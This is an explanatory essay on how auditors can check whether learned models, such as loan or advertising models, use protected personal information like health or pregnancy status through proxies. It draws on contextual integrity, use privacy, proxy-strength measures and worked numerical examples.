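# Checking whether a learned model uses personal information outside the context it came from

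## Background: contexts, norms and learned models

People usually give out personal information for a particular purpose. A patient describes symptoms to a doctor to get treatment, a shopper shows a loyalty card to get a discount, and a user tells an AI assistant about a problem to get advice. Organisations feed much of this information into learned models, which are programs whose rules come from patterns in past data instead of from a programmer. These models help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or an advertisement, so information from one part of a person's life can affect a decision in another, where they never expected it to count. This can happen even if nobody passes on the original fact, because other data can stand in for it. This kind of use is hard to define exactly and hard to check for in a given model.

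The standard example comes from the US retailer Target. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes how a Target statistician studied the purchases of women on the store's baby registry, picked out about 25 products that together indicated pregnancy, and then scored every regular female shopper in Target's database, including women who had never told the store they were pregnant. The article is best known for an anecdote about a father who complained about baby coupons addressed to his teenage daughter and then found out that she was pregnant. However, *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports that Eric Siegel, who ran the conference where the statistician had presented the work, thought it very unlikely that the model had revealed this pregnancy. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but declined to say which.

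Other companies drew similar inferences. The Federal Trade Commission's *Data Brokers* (2014), a study of nine US companies that collect and resell personal information, found that brokers sorted consumers into inferred categories such as "Expectant Parent" and "Diabetes Interest". AI assistants that remember earlier conversations have since made it possible to move personal information between contexts more directly. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) gives the example of a user who shares medical details while asking for health advice, and whose assistant later uses them when drafting an email to a colleague.

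### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, offers an explanation of what, if anything, is wrong in these cases. The user wanted the assistant to know about the illness, so the problem can't simply be that someone else learned a personal fact. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argued that information must be gathered and spread in ways that suit the context and follow its norms of distribution. Nissenbaum built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into distinct spheres, each with its own rules about who should get what.

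A context, in this theory, is a sphere of social life such as health care, education or lending. It has typical roles (physician, patient), activities (examinations, blood tests) and kinds of information (symptoms, diagnoses). It also has purposes, which in health care include relieving pain and curing disease. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, came to regard these purposes as the essence of a context. A context does not depend on location. If a patient meets her physician at the supermarket and asks about her insulin, the conversation still belongs to health care.

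The word "context" has other meanings. In 2012 the White House proposed that companies should use personal data consistently with "the context in which consumers provide the data". In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) reviewed comments about the proposal and found that people took "context" to mean a technical platform, an industry or a company's business model. If it means the business model, a lender whose business plan includes buying pharmacy records respects context when it buys them. Nissenbaum argued that the proposal would change existing practice only if "context" meant a social domain.

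Each context has informational norms. These are rules, written or unwritten, about what information about whom may pass from whom to whom, and on what terms. Privacy holds when flows of information conform to the legitimate norms of their context, and a flow that breaches them violates it. To state such a norm in full one has to fill in five parameters. Take the norm under which a patient tells her physician in confidence that she has diabetes:

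- The **subject**, the person whom the information is about, is the patient.
- The **sender** is the patient as well, though it need not be. When a laboratory reports her blood test, the laboratory is the sender and she remains the subject.
- The **recipient** is the physician, acting as a physician.
- The **information type** is a medical condition.
- The **transmission principle**, meaning the terms on which the information passes, is confidentiality.

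Changing one value at a time shows how each parameter affects whether the flow fits the norms of health care. The flow still fits if the recipient becomes another physician who will treat the patient, but not if the recipient becomes a lender, even though the subject and the information type are the same. If the physician instead sells the diagnosis, the change in transmission principle is enough to breach the norms.

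The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five parameters. Examples include consent, legal compulsion, purchase and reciprocity. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras remove reciprocity, because people on camera can't see who is watching them as they could on the street. She is replying to defenders of the cameras, who say that any passer-by can see a person in public anyway. She also cites two large survey experiments in which respondents reacted to all five parameters and interpreted descriptions differently from one another when some parameters were left out.

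Contextual integrity judges whether a flow of information fits its context, and does not presume that information should be withheld. On this account, tenants who give landlords details of their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings lose no privacy, because those flows are appropriate. A friend who tells others about one's troubled marriage has breached a norm, however freely one told the friend. A list of "sensitive" facts therefore cannot settle whether a system respects privacy, because the same diagnosis is appropriate to share at a clinic but not at a bank. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises work on language models for often reducing contextual integrity to preventing leaks of a fixed set of sensitive items. The paper also calls the theory hard to put into practice, partly because social norms are hard to define.

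The theory allows that existing norms can be bad, so a breach counts only provisionally against a practice. One then asks whose interests the new flow serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it helps or harms the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of its context because patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and that of others. The list of parameters is also open to revision. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add one for use, since a company can hold information properly and still use it improperly, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded.

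*Protected information* is the kind of information that a norm bars from a given decision. For example, a lending norm might bar information about health conditions. *Out-of-context use* occurs when a decision depends on protected information, or on a stand-in for it, in violation of the norm that governs the decision.

### Learned models

A learned model turns a description of a case into an output. The description consists of features, which are recorded items such as income, age or the number of visits to a shop. The output may be a score, a yes-or-no decision or, with a language model, a piece of text. The model calculates the output from the features using adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers on past cases with known outcomes until the model's outputs match those outcomes well.

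*Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions* (Lee, Yang and Anderson, 2024), for example, matched supermarket loyalty-card purchases to credit card payments for 30,089 people, using data from an Asian conglomerate that owns both a supermarket chain and a card issuer. The features described what people bought and how regularly they shopped, the outcome was whether they paid their card bills, and the output was a prediction of default. The researchers used these predictions to simulate a lender's decisions. People who bought cigarettes or energy drinks missed payments more often, while buyers of fresh milk and vinegar dressings tended to pay on time.

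For people without a credit score, the grocery features raised accuracy by 3.11 to 7.66 percentage points on a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers. For people who had a score, the gain over the usual data was 0.359 to 2.51 points. So a lender has an incentive to use such data, especially for applicants it knows little else about, and some of those applicants may get credit they could not otherwise get. Lee told Blumberg, who covered the group's later work in Peru for Rice University's business school, that someone who often buys healthy food is "probably more creditworthy".

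Cigarettes and healthy food are related to health as well as money. Training gives weight to any feature that predicts the outcome, regardless of whether it reflects thrift, illness or both. The lender may not know which unless somebody examines the trained model.

### Audits and access

An audit is a systematic examination based on evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. In an audit for out-of-context use, the relevant standard is an informational norm.

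An auditor's findings depend partly on how much access the model's owner gives her. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. With *black-box access*, the auditor can choose the system's inputs and study its outputs. With *white-box access*, she can also train the model further and inspect everything inside it, including the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output). *Grey-box access* covers the many arrangements in between. The paper adds *outside-the-box access*, which covers documents, training data and other information about how developers built and deploy the system.

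Casper and his co-authors argue that black-box audits can mislead because a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning stays biased. The benefit of more access depends on the question, though. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models and had simulated auditors estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the models' internals did. Access to the internals was decisive in another of their tests, where the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input.

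### A lender with 1,000 applicants

In an invented example, a lender scores 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have diabetes. It has no medical records, but it has data from a pharmacy's loyalty card, including a yes-or-no feature B that marks a certain pattern of purchases. B is present for 160 of the applicants with diabetes and 40 of the other 800. Income is high for 600 applicants and is independent of both diabetes and B, so 60% of every group has high income. Training produces a model that approves a loan only if income is high and B is absent.

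| Group | Applicants | High income | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, B present | 160 | 96 | 0 |
| Diabetes, B absent | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| No diabetes, B present | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| No diabetes, B absent | 760 | 456 | 456 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 480 |

The model approves 24 of the 200 applicants with diabetes, or 12%, and 456 of the other 800, or 57%. The gap between these rates, 45 percentage points, is the quantity that simulated auditors had to estimate in the study by Goyal and her co-authors. A model that used income alone would approve 60% of both groups, so the condition on B lowers the approval rate by 48 points for applicants with diabetes and by 3 points for everyone else. Yet the model's inputs include no diagnosis, and the lender could truthfully say that it does not collect health data.

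An auditor with black-box access could submit made-up applications and see which ones succeed, and with white-box access she could read the rule. Neither kind of access would let her compute the two approval rates, because she would need to know which applicants have diabetes, and the lender's files do not contain that information.

To show that this is out-of-context use, an audit has to establish which norm applies, whether the protected information affects the decision, and whether that effect breaks the norm. The approval rates alone are not enough to establish any of these. The norm has to come from the context of lending, and people may disagree about it. Many would want health kept out of loan decisions, while a lender might reply that illness can affect an applicant's ability to repay. The rates also don't show whether the protected information had an effect. If 12% of applicants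 with diabetes and 57% of the others had had a high income, a model that used income alone would have produced the same two rates without using B. Even if there is an effect, it may be legitimate. For example, an applicant might tell the lender about her diabetes and ask it to overlook payments she missed while in hospital. If the lender agrees, her diagnosis affects the decision on terms that she chose.

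## Holding, inferring and using information

The lender in the example can truthfully say that it collects no health data, and yet its model cuts the approval rate of applicants with diabetes by 48 points. Both statements can be true because one is about what the lender holds and the other is about what affects its decisions. Discussions of privacy often run together four different facts about a system:

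- It *holds* the protected information. For example, a lender has an applicant's diagnosis on file.
- It *could infer* the information from other data. The lender could train a model to predict diabetes from pharmacy purchases, though it might never do so.
- It *does infer* the information, which means that some step of its computation produces a value that closely tracks diabetes.
- It *uses* the information, which means that the diagnosis, or a value that tracks it, affects a decision.

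A bank may hold a diagnosis in an insurance file that its loan model never reads. A retailer may compute a pregnancy score for every customer and store the scores without using them. A lender's model may use a proxy for diabetes even though nobody at the lender has a diagnosis or tried to infer one.

### The argument for restricting use

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, argue that auditors should check for use, because nobody can reliably prevent inference. Their argument starts from the Target case and goes roughly as follows:

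1. Customers do not expect a shop's records of their purchases to give it information about their health, so the norms of shopping bar that flow.
2. The same norms allow the shop to record what each customer buys.
3. Purchases can reveal a pregnancy, so the shop can get the barred information out of the permitted information by statistics.
4. Nobody can guarantee that an organisation with strong background knowledge will be unable to draw such inferences.
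5. A workable rule therefore has to govern what the shop does. Its systems must "simulate ignorance" of the protected information, by making decisions without using it or its proxies.

A system can meet this demand either by never inferring the protected information or by inferring it without the inference affecting any decision.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which relies on an impossibility result by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and applies to data about individuals that have to remain useful. A harmless-looking receipt may suggest a pregnancy to someone who knows, say, that a certain brand of cracker is popular against morning sickness, and the shop can't foresee all the background knowledge that someone might combine with its records. But the premise only rules out a general guarantee against such inferences. A shop that deletes its receipts after a week can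 infer much less than one that keeps them for ten years, so the argument supports adding limits on use but gives no reason to drop limits on collection. Datta and colleagues likewise describe their approach as a complement to methods that restrict collection and disclosure.

The definition of **use privacy** has four parts: a program *p*, a protected information type *Z*, a population in which *Z* and the program's inputs occur together in certain proportions, and a "normative judgment oracle" *O*, which judges whether a proxy use is appropriate. Proxy use occurs when a part of the program, called a *witness*, both stands in for *Z* in that population and affects the output. The auditor sets thresholds for how strongly it must do each. The program violates use privacy if it contains a witness *w* for which *O*(*w*) is false, meaning that the oracle judges the proxy use inappropriate.

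In the lender's model, the witness would be the condition that B is absent. Whether this condition is a proxy for diabetes depends on the population as well as the program. If B were equally common among people with and without diabetes, the same rule would contain no proxy, so an auditor needs data on the people the system makes decisions about.

The definition separates a finding a computer can make from a judgement people have to make. One of the paper's experiments shows why both are necessary. The researchers trained a model to predict which secondary school students' grades were likely to suffer, and treated alcohol consumption as the protected information. Their algorithm found that the model used low study time as a proxy for drinking. They suggested that this use was appropriate, since study time is clearly relevant to grades. The statistics alone could not have shown whether the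 use was appropriate, because they would look the same for a proxy without that relevance.

### Four retailers

Datta and colleagues describe four ways a retailer might choose who sees an advertisement, to show what an auditor has to look at. In their examples, prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion indicate pregnancy, while alcohol and camping gear indicate its absence. Customers also differ in whether they look at advertisements, which is unrelated to pregnancy.

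In *explicit use*, the retailer takes pregnancy status from its pharmacy's prescription data and uses it to target advertisements for baby products. An auditor with only black-box access can detect this by submitting two customer records that are identical except for pregnancy status and checking whether the advertisements differ.

In *inferred use*, the retailer has no pregnancy field and advertises to customers who recently bought vitamins and lotion. The auditor now has no field to change, but pregnant customers will receive the advertisements more often than others. If she knows which customers were pregnant, she can see this from records of past outputs without running the system herself.

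In *no use*, the retailer chooses customers by a combination of products that is unrelated to pregnancy, such as one product that indicates pregnancy together with one that indicates its absence. The retailer could have inferred pregnancy from the same purchase history, but it chooses customers without doing so. Datta and colleagues want a definition to permit this case because so much data is associated with something protected that banning all of it would be unworkable.

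In *masked use*, the retailer targets pregnant customers and hides the pattern by also sending the advertisements to people who are not pregnant and will not look at them. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, 200 of whom are pregnant, and can identify pregnancy perfectly from purchases. Half of the pregnant customers and half of the others look at advertisements. The retailer sends baby advertisements to the 100 pregnant customers who look and the 400 other customers who don't. Half of each group receives the advertisements, so receiving them has no overall link with pregnancy, even though everyone who sees them is pregnant.

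| Case | What decides who gets the advertisement | Overall link between pregnancy and output | Access that reveals the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | Pregnancy status from the pharmacy | Yes | Black-box queries |
| Inferred use | Purchases that indicate pregnancy | Yes | Records of outputs and of who is pregnant |
| No use | Purchases unrelated to pregnancy | No | White-box, to rule out masking |
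| Masked use | Purchases that indicate pregnancy, plus decoys | No | White-box |

An auditor with white-box access can find the step in the masked program that checks for vitamins and lotion, and confirm that the other program has no such step. Datta and colleagues call it "non-trivial", rather than impossible, to separate these two cases by measuring associations from outside. In the numerical example, an auditor who examined only the customers who look at advertisements would find that every pregnant one received them and no others did. But she would have to think of dividing the customers that way, and in a real system there may be thousands of ways to divide them.

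With white-box access, the paper assumes that the operator supplies accurate information and does not try to evade the detection algorithm. Its method is therefore better suited to auditing a retailer that hides a pattern from the public than one that tries to deceive its auditor. The auditor also needs to know who is pregnant, which shops rarely record, so she may have to infer it from purchases. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that privacy depends on why information is used as well as what it is, and that the auditor's purpose is to prevent misuse. However, her inferences still create new protected information that somebody has to safeguard.

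### Norms for inferred information

An auditor who can detect an inference still has to know which norm applies to the result. Nissenbaum discusses this problem using the metaphor of a data food chain, in which analysts derive "higher-order" data from "lower-order" data. For example, a government that matches a list of welfare recipients against a list of its own employees can identify people who may be committing fraud, which it couldn't do from either list alone.

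Nissenbaum argues that whether an inference is sound has no bearing on whether the resulting flow of information is appropriate. She says the flow has to be evaluated separately, by its parameters and its effects on people and on the purposes of the context. She therefore does not accept, as general rules, two common views about how norms carry over between data and what is inferred from it. Companies often assume that the norms for the original data also apply to the inferences, so an insurer that buys a fitness-tracking company may handle predictions about a user's heart disease as loosely as her step counts. Many people have the opposite intuition, that the norms for the inferred information should also protect the original data, so records of vitamins and toiletries that could reveal a pregnancy should be protected as pregnancy information is.

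Her analogy is a fertiliser bomb. Building one is not excusable just because each ingredient is harmless, and the bomb's danger can justify controls on the ingredients. In 2011, for example, the US government proposed that large buyers of ammonium nitrate should have to register. Personal data has sometimes been restricted in a similar way, as when the United States limited the circulation of Social Security numbers after their role in identity fraud became clear.

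Some inferred categories have no ordinary name. Data brokers invented the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth who live in the country. Nissenbaum sees no sharp line for privacy between this label and "heart disease", because both sort people for different treatment. She adds that machine learning can group people by their vulnerability to some kind of targeting without forming any recognisable category. This is also a problem for use privacy, because its definition starts with a named type *Z*.

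Nissenbaum uses the term *data primitives* for what lies at the bottom of the chain, such as the electrical pulse of a mouse click, a reading from a motion sensor or a pair of GPS coordinates. People have norms about shoe orders and searches for syphilis, but not about pulses, so no informational norm covers data primitives until somebody interprets them. She describes a manufacturer of lighting and heating controls who insisted that privacy could not be designed into his system because it only recorded temperature, light and motion. Someone may be able to work out from those readings who is in which room. In another of her examples, researchers used smartphone signals to predict whether the phones' owners had an impulsivity disorder.

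Rival theories of privacy face the same problem. If privacy means control over one's data, a person can refuse to share her GPS coordinates without interpreting them, but Nissenbaum argues that consent requires understanding what one consents to. She adds that any theory must explain why some flows of data deserve protection and others don't, which requires knowing what the data mean. She offers no full solution, but proposes that companies open their inferences from data to inspection and bear the burden of showing that the results meet people's expectations and do no harm.

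Use privacy avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to how inferred information is used, rather than to the data it was inferred from. An auditor of a loan model can work without a norm for accelerometer readings if she has a norm that bars the use of impulsivity disorders in loan decisions, and data showing which borrowers have one. She can then check whether any combination of readings acts as a proxy for such a disorder. But she has no reason to run the check if nobody has yet realised that the readings reveal anything protected.

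### Can an unused inference wrong someone?

A rule that only restricts use would let a retailer compute a pregnancy score for every customer, as long as it didn't use the scores. Some philosophers think that an inference can violate a right by itself. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) discusses Samaritans Radar, a web app that a suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. The app scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who wrote them. The charity said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. Many people disagreed, and the charity permanently took the app down nine days after the launch.

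Rumbold and Wilson argue that people can give up their right to privacy only intentionally. If someone posts a tweet without realising that it reveals her depression, and would not have wanted this known, she keeps her right to privacy over that fact. They disagree with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held in 1975 that a person can give up the right by accident, for example by leaving a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it.

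Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the contrary view that anyone who has obtained information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Tim knows which car Jones drives and how car ownership correlates with voting. He may be unable to stop himself from guessing how Jones votes, and it would be strange to say he had a duty to forget what he knows. This argument is persuasive for a person's passing thoughts but less so for a company, which has to decide to build a model and score its customers. Radar does not clearly support the opposing view either, because the app passed its conclusions on to other people, and people may have objected to that rather than to the inference.

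Others object to organizations holding data, even before anyone infers anything from it. *Why Collection Matters* (Brookman and Hans, 2013) argues that consumers have a legitimate interest in whether companies collect their information at all. *Deregulating Collection* (Nissenbaum, 2017) challenges what it calls "big data exceptionalism", the view that society should give up limits on collection and regulate use instead. *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* (Schneier, 2016) reports a lecture in which Nissenbaum based her case on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, the extent to which one person can interfere in another's affairs. A shop that can work out which customers are pregnant has this kind of power over them even if it never uses it.

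Datta and his co-authors can accept these points, since they do not offer use privacy as a replacement for limits on collection. But the points restrict what a company may claim after passing an audit. Passing means that the company's decisions did not depend on the protected information, but the company may still have had no right to collect the data or draw the inference.

### Can a theory of flows cover use?

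Contextual integrity has the reverse problem. The five parameters of a norm describe how information passes between parties, and none of them covers what the recipient does with it afterwards. Suppose a borrower tells her bank about an illness to arrange a break in her payments, and the bank later counts the illness against her when she applies for a credit card. The subject, sender, recipient and information type have not changed.

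A defender of the theory can often redescribe such a case as a flow. If the bank's hardship team passed the information to its credit-scoring team, the information reached a new recipient, because Nissenbaum identifies recipients by the capacity in which they act. Or the defender could say that the borrower disclosed her illness on the condition that it would only affect the payment break, so the bank broke the transmission principle. Inferences can also count as flows. Nissenbaum argues that if a norm lets Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook breaks the norm by inferring it from her network of friends.

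These replies work less well when a single model reads everything the bank holds, there is no second team, and the borrower may never have stated any condition. Datta's proposal to add a use parameter would cover that case directly. Nissenbaum notes in its favour that US privacy rules for health and finance often refer to use, and that a company can currently obtain data by buying another company even where the law would have restricted or forbidden the two from exchanging it.

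### Use in training and use in decisions

So far, "use" has meant use in a decision about someone. An organisation can also use a person's record to train a model, and the two need separate tests. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, in a poster also titled *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, explain the difference with a table in which each row is a person and each column is a type of information. *Differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee for computations on many people's records, limits the effect of any single row on the output, while use privacy limits the effect of a protected column or a proxy for it.

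A system can have either property without the other. If the lender trained its model with differential privacy, leaving out any one borrower would hardly change the model. The model could still reject every applicant who shows B, because that pattern comes from many borrowers together. Another model might depend heavily on one past borrower's record and ignore everything related to health.

*Membership inference* means trying to tell from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data. It usually relies on the fact that a language model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on. A positive result would be evidence that the model was trained on the record, but would not show that the information in the record affects any decision.

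The evidence from a single document is usually weak. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, after adding new documents to the data. They chose each added document at random from a matched pair, then compared their model with the official one, which had trained on the same data without the insertions. The inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of the 4,832 pairs where it appeared once and was new to the model. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, their main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted ones, and a refined version detected 8.8%. A real investigator would not have such an exact comparison model. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on carefully matched data, and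 the best scored an average of 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Training on a collection of documents is easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a set. Matching is essential because the model also assigned higher probability to scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted, since it had trained on similar papers. This shift was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting a paper, so someone who compared the two models without matched papers could easily mistake one effect for the other.

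Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an ordinary membership test cannot support an accusation against the maker of a large commercial model. The accuser would have to show that the test rarely gives a false alarm. That requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the data, and the accuser cannot retrain it. A sound test is possible if the accuser prepares in advance. For example, a publisher could add a number, chosen at random from a million possibilities, to an article before releasing it. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that it ranks this number among its ten most probable is at most 10 in 1,000,000. Zhang and colleagues also accept proofs based on watermarks, or on getting the model to reproduce long passages of the data.

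## Proxies and redundant encodings

If a lender tries to stop using health information by deleting feature B and retraining its model, the new model may still treat applicants with diabetes much as the old one did. The pharmacy's records may also show who buys glucose test strips, sugar-free sweets and foot cream, and training will give weight to any combination of these purchases that predicts missed payments as B did.

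*Redundant encoding* means that several features carry the same information, so deleting one feature does not remove that information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists it among the ways to discriminate against a group, in which someone replaces an explicit test for group membership with a test that is equivalent in practice. A well-known form is redlining, in which banks refuse to serve certain neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or not white.

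Dwork and her co-authors used redundant encoding to argue against "fairness through blindness", the idea that a system is fair if it ignores attributes such as sex and race. They said that deleting the Facebook fields for sex and for interest in men or women would almost surely not hide a user's homosexuality. In an informal study, the sexual preferences of a man's male friends had already predicted whether he was interested in men. They also warned that an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if the user, the advertising network and the advertisers are all unaware of it.

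Deleting the obvious proxies as well may not help. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model without them will use less intuitive ones. An insurer's model that can't use genetic tests or family history might use television viewing, spending habits and location data instead. Prince and Schwarcz call this "virtually inevitable" when the protected trait helps predict the outcome in a way that no permitted data capture more directly. This seems right for a model with thousands of inputs, but a model with five may have nothing to replace the deleted feature with.

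A combination of features can also reveal information that none of them reveals alone. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that the language someone speaks at home is a much better indicator of whether they are an immigrant once one knows which country the home is in. In the extreme case, two yes-or-no features are each present for half of the people with diabetes and half of everyone else, but people with diabetes always have exactly one of them and everyone else has both or neither. Neither feature alone helps predict diabetes, but the two together identify it without error, so an auditor who checked the features one at a time would miss it.

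### Measuring how well a feature stands in

The most familiar measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. B has a correlation of 0.75 with diabetes in the lender example. Correlation doesn't suit a feature like a postcode, whose values have no natural order.

An alternative is to predict the protected information and count the errors. Plain accuracy is misleading, because someone who guessed that none of the 1,000 applicants had diabetes would be right 80% of the time. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses the *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates in the two groups. Guessing that nobody has diabetes gives a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Guessing from B misses 40 of the 200 applicants with diabetes (20%) and wrongly flags 40 of the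 other 800 (5%), so its balanced error rate is 12.5%.

Feldman and his co-authors connected this measure to a rule of thumb in US employment law, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is at most 80% of another's. The lender's approval rates are 12% and 57%, a ratio of 21%. They proved that a dataset allows such a disparity if and only if someone can predict group membership from it with a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8, where β is the success rate of the disadvantaged group. For the lender, β is 0.12, so the threshold is 48.5%.

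The main idea of the proof is that a decision with unequal success rates is itself a predictor. Guessing that every applicant the lender rejects has diabetes misses 12% of those who have it and wrongly flags 43% of the others, for a balanced error rate of 27.5%. The threshold approaches 50% as β approaches zero, so a disparity becomes hard to tell from chance when the lender approves hardly anyone in the group.

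This test needs only the data, so it lets a company keep its model secret but cannot show what the model does. The lender's data would fail because they include B, even if the lender used income alone and approved 60% of both groups.

Datta and colleagues measure a proxy's strength with *entropy*, the average amount of information, in bits, that one gains by learning a value. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. To calculate it, one multiplies the probability *p* of each possible value by log₂(1/*p*) and adds up the results. Their formula for the strength of X as a proxy for Z is

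1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

Here H(X,Z) is the entropy of the pair, and H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once X is known. The result, a form of *normalised mutual information*, is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It does not depend on how the values are labelled, so a feature that marked the absence of B's pattern would have the same strength as B.

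In the lender example, 20% of applicants have diabetes and 20% show B, so H(Z) and H(B) are both 0.722 bits. Both are true of 16% of applicants, only diabetes of 4%, only B of 4%, and neither of 76%, which gives a joint entropy of 1.095 bits. Once B is known, 1.095 − 0.722 = 0.373 bits of uncertainty about diabetes remain. The same amount of uncertainty about B remains once diabetes is known. These two amounts add up to 0.746 bits, so the strength of B is 1 − 0.746/1.095, or about 0.32.

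That may seem low for a feature that lets someone guess correctly for 92% of applicants. The effect of any limit on proxy strength therefore depends on the measure. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law article, suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on permissible "proxy power" as courts and builders of algorithms learn more. A cap of 0.5 would forbid B if applied to correlation but permit it if applied to normalised mutual information.

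### Prediction in one direction or both

Enough inputs taken together can predict almost any protected fact. Suppose each of the 1,000 applicants has a different shopping record, and an expert could tell from the whole record whether the applicant has diabetes. If a proxy only had to predict the protected fact, without the fact also predicting the proxy, the record would be a perfect proxy, and so would the inputs of nearly every large model. Even the retailer in the earlier "no use" example, which chose customers by a combination of products unrelated to pregnancy, would count as using a proxy for pregnancy.

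Datta and his co-authors therefore require prediction in both directions. X is a *perfect proxy* for Z if one can calculate Z from X and X from Z without error. The shopping record is not a perfect proxy, because one cannot predict exactly what someone bought from whether she has diabetes. The record has an entropy of log₂(1,000), or 9.97 bits, and diabetes accounts for only 0.722 of them, so the record's strength as a proxy is 0.07.

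| Feature | Who has it | Correlation with diabetes | Balanced error rate | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 60% of every group | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 160 of the 200 with diabetes, 40 of the other 800 | 0.75 | 12.5% | 0.32 |
| Purchase of insulin needles | 10 of the 200 with diabetes, nobody else | 0.20 | 47.5% | 0.03 |
| Whole shopping record | Everyone has a different one | Not defined | 0% | 0.07 |

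The two-way requirement also helps identify which part of an input is a proxy for the protected information. In an example from Datta and colleagues, only the final digit of a zip code is a proxy for race. A model counts as using the proxy if it extracts that digit and uses it, but not merely because it reads the zip code. An auditor has to look inside the model to find such a step.

Tschantz shows that requiring a proxy to work in both directions can be counterintuitive. At a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, you can infer a user's sex from their locker number, but you can't infer much about the number from their sex, so the number is not a two-way proxy. Datta's group told him that a program can still derive a proxy from the number by working out which room the locker is in, but this reply works only if the program contains a step that does so.

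The requirement also misses features that identify a small part of a group with certainty. If the lender rejected everyone who bought insulin needles, it would turn down ten people, all of whom have diabetes. Yet this feature has a strength of only 0.03. An auditor can't fix the problem by lowering the threshold, because any threshold low enough to flag needle purchases would also flag the whole shopping record, which has a strength of 0.07.

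### Capacity, use and effect

A strong proxy does no harm if the model ignores it. Tschantz surveyed earlier definitions of proxies and proxy discrimination and found that they combine seven relationships between the feature, the protected information (which he calls the target) and the model's output. The lender's model clearly has five of them.

| Relationship | Question | The lender's model |
|---|---|---|
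| Capacity | Can the feature stand in for the target? | Yes, B has a strength of 0.32 |
| Proxy use | Does the feature affect the output? | Yes, for applicants with high income |
| Target unused | Does the model work without the target itself? | Yes, it has no diagnoses |
| Bottom-line impact | Is the output associated with the target? | Yes, the approval rates are 12% and 57% |
| Consequential use | Does the use of the feature produce that association? | Yes, both rates would be 60% without B |
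| Capacity-induced use | Does the model use the feature *because* it can stand in for the target? | Unknown without data on repayment and diabetes |
| Substitution | Does the model use the feature *because* it lacks the target? | Unknown without training a second model |

Tschantz calls the last three relationships second-order because in each, one relationship causes another. The simpler relationships can occur together without this causal link. For example, a model might use a weak proxy for diabetes but approve fewer people with diabetes for an unrelated reason, such as their income. It would then have both proxy use and a bottom-line impact, but the proxy use would not be consequential.

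Capacity-induced use and substitution usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Some training methods give weight to every feature that correlates with the outcome. Such a method might use B because B tracks diabetes, and would keep using it if the lender added the diagnosis, which is capacity-induced use without substitution. Substitution can also occur without capacity-induced use. For example, a lender barred from using diagnoses might buy expensive employment records that predict repayment equally well but are unrelated to diabetes.

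To test for substitution, an auditor can train one model with the protected information, such as a diagnosis, and one without it. If another feature gets much less weight in the model with the diagnosis, that feature was probably substituting for the diagnosis in the model without it. Tschantz cautions that the result can depend on the training method, since methods differ in how they split weight between features that carry the same information.

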